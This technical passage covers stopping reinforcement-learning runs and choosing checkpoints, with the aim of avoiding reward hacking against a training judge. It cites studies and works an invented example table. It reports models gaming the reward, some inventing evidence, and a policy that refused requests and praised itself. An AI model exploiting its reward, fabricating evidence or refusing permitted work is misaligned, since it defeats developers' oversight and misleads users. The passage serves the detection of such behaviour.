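Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of what a badly timed stop costs. If x is the distance travelled divided by the distance at the peak, both measured as the square root of KL, the policy keeps this share of its peak gain:

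x(1 − log x)

Stopping halfway to the peak keeps 85% of the gain, while going twice as far as the peak keeps 61%. Stopping anywhere between 0.70 and 1.33 times the peak distance keeps at least 95%. Small errors in either direction therefore lose little of the gain, but large errors lose more when the stop is too late than when it is too early.

That calculation assumes a smooth curve with one peak, but some gains come late. In *T1* (2026), an agent learning to work in a computer terminal rose from 49.4% to 56.2% on a held-out benchmark within ten steps, then reached 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. A developer who stopped after the first ten steps would have missed more than half of the improvement. Olmo 3.1 likewise made most of its gain on IFBench after step 750.

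The training recipe can also cause a plateau. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), accuracy levelled off because the learning rate had decayed. Another 2,000 steps at a constant rate raised accuracy under lenient scoring from 0.300 to 0.408.

Training too long does lasting harm only if the developer keeps the wrong checkpoint. In *BuggyMLE*, the team continued one run for 50 steps past its best checkpoint, saw the held-out score fall, and kept the earlier checkpoint. The extra steps used computing time but provided evidence that the peak had passed. When compute allows, it makes sense to train somewhat beyond the suspected peak and then return to the best checkpoint.

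*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes automatically stopping a run when its score on an independent evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeping the best checkpoint. In simulations, this rule caught 99% of the runs that exploited the reward and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended 64.5% of healthy runs early, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the exploiting runs. The researchers chose the shapes of the simulated curves, so real runs could give much worse results.

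Two consecutive falls in score are also weak evidence of a real decline, because they often occur on a plateau. If true quality is flat and each score has independent random error, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. Over ten evaluations, the chance of at least one such sequence is about 77%. A safer rule would also require the latest score to be clearly below the best one, for example by at least two standard errors.

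### Choosing a checkpoint

The following procedure requires checkpoints saved throughout the run and a reference score independent of the training judge.

1. **Write the rule down before the run.** It should name the reference score, the checkpoints to compare, the margin of error, and the largest acceptable loss on other benchmarks. The team behind *InfoMem* (2026) fixed its rule before comparing benchmarks and chose the earlier checkpoint in a tie.
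2. **Choose on one set of prompts and report on another.** This avoids the upward bias in a best checkpoint's score.
3. **Find the peak from averages.** Kenton and colleagues averaged neighbouring evaluations and picked the step with the highest lower bound on accuracy, which makes a lucky score less likely to win.
4. **Take the shortest run within error of the peak.** One standard error of the difference between the two checkpoints is a reasonable margin. If that checkpoint breaks a limit on another benchmark, look for one nearby that doesn't.
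5. **Date the suspected onset and read answers from both sides of it.** Look for a trick in late, high-scoring answers, count it at widely spaced checkpoints, and then check more closely where the count rises.

Testing checkpoints on new prompts does not guard against judge exploitation if the training judge still grades the responses. *PragReST* (2026) chose checkpoints this way, using a fresh set of questions but the same judge that had supplied the reward. Its method does guard against picking a favourite checkpoint by hand.

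A reference score can also be too narrow. In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to grade answers against rubrics, using a copy of the same model to score its reasoning and supply the reward. On 100 prompts with human-verified labels, its grading accuracy rose from 73.7% at the chosen checkpoint, near step 130, to 75.9% at step 200. Selecting on this accuracy alone would have meant choosing the last checkpoint. The team chose the earlier one because their index also measured how accurate the reward scores were, and that accuracy had begun to fall.

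Separate benchmarks supported that choice. From the chosen checkpoint to the final one, the model's accuracy at grading HealthBench answers fell from 85.9% to 82.9%, and the correlation between its grades and human ratings of summaries fell from 0.441 to 0.345. The choice mattered much less with a 27-billion-parameter model, because the two checkpoints scored about the same on most benchmarks.

In this invented example of the procedure, each score is an average over neighbouring checkpoints, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.2 points.

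| Step | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score, selection prompts | 56.0 | 60.1 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 60.5 |
| High-scoring answers with the trick | 2% | 3% | 6% | 19% | 41% | 78% |

The score peaks at 63.2 at step 500, and any score of at least 62.0 is within error of that peak. The shortest run that qualifies ends at step 400, with a score of 62.4. With a 15% threshold, over-optimisation starts between steps 400 and 500, so keeping the step 400 checkpoint avoids most of the judge exploitation while scoring less than a point below the peak. If that checkpoint scores 61.5 on the reporting prompts, the developer should publish 61.5 rather than 62.4.

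The decision is harder if the trick was already common at step 300. A polite closing sentence does little damage, and a developer might accept it in exchange for better answers. If the model was inventing evidence, the developer would have reason to choose an earlier checkpoint, or to fix the judge and train again.

Sometimes the reference score never peaks, so the rule selects a checkpoint near the end of the run. That could have been right for Olmo 3.1, which was still improving when training stopped. But it would have been badly wrong for the Llama policy that refused requests and praised itself, so someone should still read a few answers.
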